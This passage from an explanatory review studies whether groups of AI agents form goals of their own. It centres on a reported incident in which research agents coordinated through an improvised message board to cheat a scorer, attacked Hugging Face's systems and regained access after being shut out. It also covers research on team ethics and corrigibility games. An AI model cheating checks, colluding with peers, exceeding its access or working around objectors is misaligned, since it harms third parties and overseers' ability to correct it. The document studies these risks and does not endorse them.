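The underlying records are more reliable. An analyst traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author, which suggests that few participants are missing. But OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the published report paraphrases the rest. OpenAI had also shut down the research model, so the investigators could not question it or repeat the test under other conditions.

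### Whose goal it was

The best candidate for a group goal is finding a general way to make the scorer accept answers to impossible exercises. A group with this goal would share discoveries that help other members and abandon any project that turned out to be unrelated to the scorer.

Nobody assigned this goal. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. The instructions gave agents no reason to help with each other's exercises. But OpenAI had asked each agent to obtain a flag, and the group pursued the same aim for every agent, without the restrictions. Each agent probably brought the tendency to cheat from its training, where OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common and had sometimes earned rewards.

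Although some members thought they had nothing to lose, others clearly gave up their own tasks for the joint aim. Agents built tools for exercises other than their own, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its exercise into work for the swarm. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and looked for whatever might be useful to the collective.

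A small fraction of the agents on the board kept to their own exercise. A few saw the attack on Hugging Face, called it unethical and declined to join, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Any group goal therefore belonged to most of the agents on the board, but not all.

### Whether the group outlived its members

The hand-over from founder to successor is weak evidence that a goal survived the replacement of a member. Both agents had the same exercise, so the successor had its own reason to continue the work. The founder was also still running that afternoon.

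The agents that joined later are more informative. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the board during the attack usually joined the attack very quickly. Some participants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the aim was not confined to one model, although both models came from the same developer and faced the same exercises.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 agents that the analysts had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone, and activity fell sharply. Many ordinary members had stopped at the same time, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Activity would therefore be expected to fall whether or not the group depended on its leaders.

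By 13 July the remaining agents had a new coordinator, had begun signing their messages, and had moved their main effort from Hugging Face back to OpenAI's own systems. After that date, another set of agents found the board and also began signing messages. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain access to its systems on 19 July. Newcomers thus took up earlier agents' tools and habits, but it is less clear that they also took over the original aim, because the METR and Redwood investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

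### Continuity or rediscovery

Agents had already built a message board before the one of 8 July. On 12 May, during training, an agent used the same service to ask whether others had a file it needed, and such notes grew into a board. By early July the agents' heavy use had knocked out the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing every message on 6 July. The managers responsible for the response did not realise how significant the board was. On 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again.

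The new agents probably rediscovered the idea of a board rather than rebuilding what an earlier group had lost, since no message survived to tell them what the old agents had done. The founder of the main board did not know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier by a different method. If agents came up with the idea twice in one day, it must occur readily to agents that are stuck and have this service available. The agents that found the main board were also astonished to find others there, which would be odd if they were a group returning to its meeting place.

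A third explanation lies between the other two. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, and in rare cases agents learned to use improvised channels, a behaviour that training reinforced. The model could therefore have kept the habit even though the messages were gone. One could test this by giving the exercises to a version of the model from before May. If that version set up a board just as readily, exposure to the earlier board would not have mattered.

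Anderson sees the board's return as an example of selection, in which events that wipe out groups of agents leave behind the most persistent ones. This kind of selection requires the survivors to pass something on. After 6 July, only the model itself could have carried anything over, so what persisted was a tendency of individual agents.

### New routes and predictions

Many of the agents changed their approach when they were blocked. The successor simultaneously pursued three broad ways of deceiving the scorer, and it put new agents in charge of stalled projects. When Hugging Face looked promising, hundreds of agents left other work to join the attack. The successor then asked some of them to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the exercises. They found none, and the successor seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

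It is harder to tell whether a group goal predicts behaviour better than the members' own goals do. The AI analysts examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and labelled their motives, allowing more than one per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
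| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software in an exercise | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, nearly every agent joined for a reason that could have improved its own result, and only about a fifth expressed a wish to help others. An agent that wanted only to pass its exercise would have had good reason to join.

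The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents cared more about the scorer. This matters because a stolen solution would help only agents working on that exercise, whereas a way past the scorer would help all of them. Still, an agent could want either one for its own benefit.

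The agents shared their work more freely than self-interest would predict. Once one agent had found a way past the scorer, all of them could use it, so a selfish agent would have left the search to others. The investigators noticed no such free-riding. Agents rarely made explicit trades, in which one helped another in return for the same favour.

The gap closes if each agent also tends to help its peers and accept assignments from them. Individual goals then predict almost everything that the group goal predicts, including that some agents would volunteer. But it is unclear whether that tendency counts as a goal the members had on their own, because an agent working alone has nobody to help. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from other agents among the causes of the incident. One example is the agent that forgot its doubts after a peer posted "GO". Contact with the group had changed such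 agents. On this sign, the group goal predicts behaviour clearly better than the assigned tasks do, but only slightly better than assigned tasks combined with a habit of cooperation.

### The deflationary reading

One can explain most of the incident without a group goal, starting with the exercises. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up only 22% of the test, but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An exercise from the unsolved set was therefore

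(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. The board mostly brought together agents with the same kind of problem.

Most of the agents also ran on the same model, so they were likely to have similar ideas, as when 18 of Anthropic's coding agents chose the same name for a branch. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it believes the agents extended this habit to agents they didn't know. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the research model's training runs.

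The agents also falsely believed that OpenAI checked more than the flag. If they had known that it checked only the flag, they could have passed within hours of setting up the board, without needing to deceive anyone. Agents learned about the supposed check from ExploitGym's paper and from each other. For example, the founder told its successor that the scorer was strict. The AI Village's false belief in a contact list had spread in much the same way.

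Finally, the 1,200 participants were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and they were not typical. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to participate.

A later experiment fits this reading. When OpenAI ran the exercises with the scaffold and instructions from its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some tests. The behaviour evidently depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up each agent. But the experiment measured whether agents start such behaviour, and a group that has already formed might be harder to stop.

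The deflationary reading explains well why the agents wanted the same thing, but it explains less convincingly how they organised the work. Correlated behaviour can account for the agents that acted alike, but others took on different jobs, waited for each other's permission or ended their runs so that others could learn something. They could do this because they exchanged messages, so similarity between the models cannot by itself explain how the group was organised. However, most members already had reason to pursue the group's aim, so this is a better example of collective organisation than of a goal that only the group had.

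### The dispute over its meaning

Rao describes the two extremes of the debate. Some commentators see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, with institutions, self-sacrifice and a culture that agents hand down to successors. Sceptics see an ordinary security failure in a badly isolated test.

Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, argues that the agents developed no malicious intentions and merely operated within an inadequate system of scoring and detection, and that treating them like people distracts from OpenAI's technical blunders. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* also rejects talk of "rogue AI" and secret civilisations. The point about blunders is fair, since an OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board in late May, and on 27 June staff who had linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym advised that the run did not need to stop. But weak controls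 explain only how the agents were able to communicate and reach outside systems, not why agents that could have worked separately set up owners, vetoes and recruiters.

Newport (2026) argued in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that an agent swarm is better described as "a prompt management strategy", in which one program splits a job into smaller prompts. That description fits ordinary coding tools. On 1 September, Newport added a correction because the METR report implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. No program had decided which of these agents would work for which others.

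Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion, saying in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Cotra considers the incident far more severe than earlier cases in which single agents cheated on tests, because so many agents cooperated on projects that outlasted individual runs, and worries that a later group might try harder to hide from people. This view doesn't require the group to have a goal of its own, since agents that each aim to cheat and are willing to help each other do it could be dangerous enough. The evidence on hiding is more reassuring so far, because the agents in July often tried to fool automated checks but rarely considered how to evade humans.

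OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot, but describes the group as an "ecosystem" and not a perfectly coherent intelligence. That description fits the records of ignored holds and agents that left. In its technical report, OpenAI also claims that the collective achieved its objectives. The agents did gain access to Hugging Face's systems, but they never found the general way past the scorer that most of them were looking for.

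The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Anderson is research strategist, published an interpretation that is more about future groups than this one. Anderson expects rogue swarms to develop more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and so to start a group, and group members with such goals have more reason to recruit others. To support this wider concern, Anderson cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which reported that Mythos 5 agents also coordinated across separate test runs without permission.

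The founder fits the first part of this argument, since it asked for help only when it was stuck. The second part is harder to judge. Anderson did not have the METR and Redwood findings and assumed that the group had kept to the modest goal of finding answers. But the agents had the answers within hours, and went on to seek a method that would work for every exercise, then any access that might be useful. That looks like growing ambition, and two-thirds of the sampled joiners were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. However, each new goal also served the previous one, and the successor's apparent loss of interest in Hugging Face suggests that at least one leading agent still remembered what the access was for.

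## Controlled comparisons and formal tests of group goals

The METR and Redwood investigators could read what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but they couldn't rerun the events with one thing changed. Even a complete record of actions is usually consistent with several goals. Researchers can rule out some of those goals by intervening in a system and by giving the same job to a single agent.

### What observation leaves open

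Suppose two agents write a weekly newsletter together and every issue has 800 words. The pair may be aiming for 800 words, or each agent may have a habit of writing 400. An editor could find out which by making the first agent write 600 words one week, but not by reading more issues. The second agent will cut its part to 200 if the pair is aiming for 800 words. If each agent has a habit, the second will write its usual 400 and the issue will have 1,000.

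Even if the second agent cuts its part, the goal remains uncertain, because the agents may be trying to fill one printed page, which happens to hold 800 words. To check this, the editor could enlarge the print so that a page holds only 600 words and see whether the newsletter gets shorter. An intervention can distinguish between two goals only if agents pursuing one would respond differently from agents pursuing the other.

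The editor should also ask one copy of the model to write the whole newsletter. If it also writes 800 words, that is probably the model's usual length for a newsletter rather than an effect of the pair. If it writes 1,500, something about working together affects the length, though this could be as simple as an instruction that limits each agent's part.

Jørgensen and colleagues connect this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, a field that tries to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers in that field have found that they generally can't identify the goal from behaviour alone.

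Developers can also intervene in training. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced its models' lying and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs still saw that model join price agreements. Still, if changing how each member is trained makes cartels rarer, much of the cause lies in the individual members.

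### Synergy in a guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a game that researchers had earlier used with people. Each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see each other's numbers or know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

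Agents that all make the same guess usually can't win. If the target is 137 and ten agents each guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, the total is 140, which is too high, and the group can switch between the two forever. Seven agents guessing 14 and three guessing 13 would hit the target, but the agents have no way to agree on who should guess which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received the rules and advice to keep halving the range of possible numbers. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added a request to think about what the others might guess and to choose a number that complements theirs.

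The three conditions had similar success rates, so Riedl looked at how the groups coordinated. The main concept is synergy, information about an outcome that group members carry jointly but none carries alone. The standard example uses two random bits, X and Y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outcome Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
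| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before anyone looks at the bits, Z is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Someone who learns that X is 0 still has no idea whether Z is 0 or 1. The same is true of Y. Someone who knows both bits knows Z for certain. If I stands for the uncertainty that a piece of knowledge removes, then

I(X; Z) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(Y; Z) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

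I(X, Y; Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

In general, the information that two sources carry about an outcome has four parts:

I(X, Y; Z) = unique to X + unique to Y + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is information that either source could supply alone. If X, Y and Z were all copies of one coin toss, the whole bit would be redundancy, whereas in the exclusive-or example it is all synergy.

Riedl applies this to the game in several ways. One measure takes each pair of agents and calculates how much synergy their current guesses carry about the pair's next guesses. Another compares the group's error (its total minus the target) with the individual guesses:

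S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

Here V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess. S is positive if the current error predicts the next one better than the guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. A third measure, I₃, is the information that three agents' guesses together carry about the group's next error. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data, because small samples can make these measures look positive by chance.

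| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃ above the level in shuffled data | No | No | Yes |

Agents in the third condition also differed most consistently, for instance because some regularly guessed high and others low. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group directed at a goal. Yet the third condition had the fewest groups with significant pairwise synergy. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair also provided almost no further information about where the group was heading. These groups seem to have coordinated mainly by aligning with the common total, rather than through complicated dependence on one another.

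Some of the evidence for synergy is fragile. On the measure S, about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the case for synergy on this measure depends on pooling the groups. The results of the pairwise test also vary with how the test is set up. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the third condition failed the version that corrects for a steady trend over time (p = 0.991), but it was the only condition to pass the version that corrects for agents that keep halving the range (p = 0.025).

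Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Personas raised the success rate from 60% to 75% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51% to 71% with Qwen3. Adding an instruction to think about the other agents lowered the rates to 71% and 58%. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others might be guessing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, won at most 14% of its games. All five models are from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may coordinate differently.

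### Why synergy is not yet a goal

An exclusive-or circuit has the maximum synergy possible for two bits, but it doesn't steer towards any outcome. If someone cuts one of its wires, it does nothing to restore the output. Riedl also warns against inferring thought from synergy, which describes how parts relate to a whole and occurs in very simple systems.

A group can also share a goal without any synergy. Ten agents that follow the same written plan carry the same information about what the group will do next, which is redundancy. In Riedl's data, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. That makes sense if a team needs both a common aim and different contributions to it.

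Riedl gave the agents their common aim in this game. Every prompt told the agent to help its group reach the hidden number, and the third prompt also told it to complement the others. An intervention like the newsletter editor's would not reveal a further goal. If a researcher forced one agent to guess 40, the total would be too high and the others would lower their guesses, but each would only be following its own instructions. Synergy measures could still help researchers find groups worth investigating, if they then check what the group does when something blocks it.

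### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a definition based on whether a simple model with one agent can replace a detailed model with several and still predict the effects of interventions.

1. The detailed model, M, includes every agent's action, other relevant facts such as the payoff, and the rule that produces each of them. The rule behind an agent's action is its policy, and it may depend on the other rules.

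2. A policy belongs to an agent with the utility function U, a score for every outcome, if it is a rational response to U whatever the other rules are. In the usual version, the agent chooses the policy s with the highest expected score, given all the other rules c:

   s maximises E[U | s, c]

Under the definition, an agent is non-trivial only if changing the other rules can change how it behaves. This condition excludes empty goals, which fit any behaviour.

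3. The simple model, M*, has one variable for the action of the whole group. A translation τ turns the members' actions into a group action. A second translation, ω, turns an intervention in the detailed model into one in the simple model.

4. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

   P(τ(V) | M, y) = P(V* | M*, ω(y))

V and V* are the variables of the two models. P is the set of all outcome patterns that can occur when every agent responds rationally to the others.

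The left side of the equation is what we get by intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result. The right side is what we get by translating the intervention first and then applying it to the simple model. If the two sides are always equal, and the group's policy in M* is a rational response to some U, we can treat the group as a single agent with utility function U.

A simple example shows how demanding this is. Suppose two coding agents each choose a file format, and their programs work together only if the formats match. The agents share the same payoff, and the new format is better than the old one.

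| | Second agent uses old format | Second agent uses new format |
|---|---|---|
| First agent uses old format | 1 | 0 |
| First agent uses new format | 0 | 2 |

The team does not count as one agent, even though its members have identical goals. If both agents are using the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, because the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The detailed model therefore allows two stable outcomes, both old or both new. A single agent in charge of both programs would always choose the new format, so the two sides of the equation differ.

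If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose the new format. If a researcher then raised the payoff for the old format to 3, both would switch back, as a single agent would. So the same two members with the same payoff may or may not form one agent, depending on how they reason about each other.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member ever changes its policy when the other rules change. The result requires that interventions on the members can produce every possible change in the simple model, and that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's action depends. For example, two coding agents with a fixed instruction to use the new format would keep using it whatever the payoffs were, and so would the pair. The result would rule out collective agency in few of the cases from real deployments, because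 language-model agents adjust to almost anything they read.

The two models can also match approximately. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the errors in these predictions with those of a forecast that ignored the changes.

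| How each country decides | Reduction in error from treating it as one agent |
|---|---|
| Payments make citizens report their true preferences, and the country picks the best total | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the way a group makes decisions can determine whether it behaves like an agent. Similarly, changing who can veto or approve work in a language-model team might change whether the team behaves like an agent, even if the models stayed the same.

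The definition doesn't depend on where a goal came from, so the two coding agents could form a single agent even if an employer had assigned their goal. It also applies only to agents that have stopped adapting to each other and settled into a stable pattern. Jørgensen and colleagues have not yet tried it on language-model agents. They suggest using it to check whether AI systems are secretly working together when they are assigned to debate each other so that people can judge which is right.

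### Organisations of agents that behaved worse than one

Most observed cases lack a single-agent baseline. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide one in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to a team of agents and to one agent running on the same model. In each task, the most profitable solution was likely to be unethical.

Ten tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentioned that low-income and minority customers were its most profitable. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed each other before one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion. Language models scored the proposals for business value and for how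 well they followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles to get as many views as possible, using a dataset in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

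Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, the teams' ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the difference came from single agents refusing more often, since a refusal received a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a very large effect. For proposals to grow a social media company, the average ethics score was 6.53 for single agents and 3.41 for teams.

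Human raters also scored the teams lower than the single agents, but by a smaller margin than the language model did. They judged 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, while the model gave the teams 0.42 and the single agents 0.85. The difference between teams and single agents was 0.87 standard deviations for the human raters and 1.74 for the model.

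In one answer to the bank's request, a single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed fairer loans instead. This answer scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed finding profitable customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. Its answer scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5. If upgrading the model had simply made every agent more cautious, the gap between teams and single agents would have stayed the same. They separated the two effects with the equation

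score = β₁ × team + β₂ × new model + β₃ × (team × new model)

where "team" and "new model" are each 1 or 0, and the consulting analysis also adjusts for the task. The gap is β₁ with Opus 4.1 and β₁ + β₃ with Opus 4.5. The table gives the teams' score minus the single agents' score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
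| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The ethics gap between teams and single agents almost vanished in two of the settings. It did not change in the third, the news task, where Opus 4.5 made both more ethical by the same amount. The researchers found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored low on ethics, or with GPT-5 mini, whose teams often failed to send emails in the right format. Working in a team therefore doesn't always make agents less ethical, but tests of a single agent can be misleading about how a team will behave.

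### A common aim or nobody's responsibility

When some consulting agents raised ethical concerns or refused to take part, others ignored them and then stopped emailing them. This detail most resembles a group defending its goal, because the group worked around the agents who objected.

But the client had assigned the goal of higher profit. That doesn't explain why the teams dropped ethical limits that the same model usually observed when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues attribute this to how the teams divided their work. Agents with broad roles tended to raise concerns, while those responsible for financial projections or web searches did their part without considering the whole plan. An agent that needs figures for a projection gets nothing useful from one that sends only objections, so it could stop writing to that agent without intending to silence it.

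Reviewers did little to help. In one run of the news task, an agent found a strategy that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced program itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer can make agents less careful, as in what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where people in a group fail to act because each assumes that someone else will. They report that simply adding more review did not close the gap.

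Diffusion of responsibility explains these results better than a group goal does, because it also explains why agents with narrow tasks raised fewer concerns. The consulting gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, which suggests that much depends on how each member treats requests from its colleagues. But the researchers identified these causes by reading transcripts, so the explanation is less certain than the gap.

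Researchers could test whether dividing the work explains a team's unethical proposal by giving the same narrow tasks, one at a time, to a single agent that starts each with an empty memory. If the final proposal were just as unethical, dividing the work would be enough to cause the problem, even without a group. Researchers could also write the ethical limits into every agent's task. A team with an unethical aim of its own would probably look for a way around the limits, whereas agents that had merely overlooked them would probably comply.

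### Ideas that spread between agents

Diffusion of responsibility can make a group behave badly without changing what any member wants, but agents may also persuade each other to want something new. In the coding teams that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, some planted beliefs spread, though a short warning stopped nearly all of this spread.

Anderson concludes that this risk is currently easy to reduce, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. The researchers chose the beliefs, whereas the ideas most likely to spread through a real group may be ones the agents come up with while working, such as a shortcut that helps with everyone's task. A warning against strange doctrines might not make an agent suspicious of useful advice. Anderson also mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues on ideas that pass between models through subliminal associations.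 Such ideas would be much harder to filter because the text doesn't state them.

### Correctable alone, uncorrectable together

A group might also resist human correction even if none of its members would do so alone. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to stop or change it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models an agent that is unsure whether a person wants it to do something. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

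Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for approval, a perfectly rational person will approve the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction.

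People make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that if the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve, it prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Here μ is the value the agent expects from the action, σ is its uncertainty about that value, and β measures how error-prone it thinks the person is. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the agent waits when β is at most 2.

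The same paper adds a second agent. An earlier version illustrates the problem with two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for its government or switch off. Each cell lists the first system's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
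| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. By this test, each system is corrigible on its own. If both are running and both wait, neither gains by switching to acting. But both acting is also stable, because a system that switched to waiting would get 2 instead of 3. Agrawal and colleagues count a group as incorrigible if it has even one stable outcome in which a member prefers not to wait.

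The pair can therefore bypass its governments, but it doesn't have to. Let q be the probability that the other system acts, and assume that it otherwise waits. Acting is then worth 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q, while waiting is worth 2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4q. Acting is better only if q is more than two-thirds, so each system's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. Anderson quotes one of OpenAI's agents in July giving "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

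The paper's general results apply to a somewhat different situation, in which the two agents and one human all receive the same payoff. The agents choose at the same time and may disagree about what their actions are worth, but each knows what the other believes. The human knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. The value of both agents acting depends only on the value of each action alone.

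If the two values add up, one agent's action doesn't change whether the other's is worthwhile, so the group is corrigible exactly when both agents are. The same holds for larger groups. When the values combine in other ways, for instance because two repairs interfere with each other, corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group. Agrawal and colleagues call the favourable result fragile because it depends on the values adding exactly. But if everyone knew the true values and the human never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting, no matter how the values combined.

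*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reports more encouraging results for some special cases. In one, it works out when two agents will accept correction if they are unsure which of two games they are playing. In another, an attacker faces a defender, and only the defender has to be corrigible. All of this work is mathematical and concerns idealised agents, so it shows what could go wrong in a language-model team but not how often.

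A group can resist correction without having a goal of its own. In the cable example, both systems get 3 when they act and could have had 6 by waiting. A single agent that chose for both and wanted the highest total would wait. Like the coding agents stuck with the old file format, the two systems end up with the worse outcome because they are not acting as one agent.
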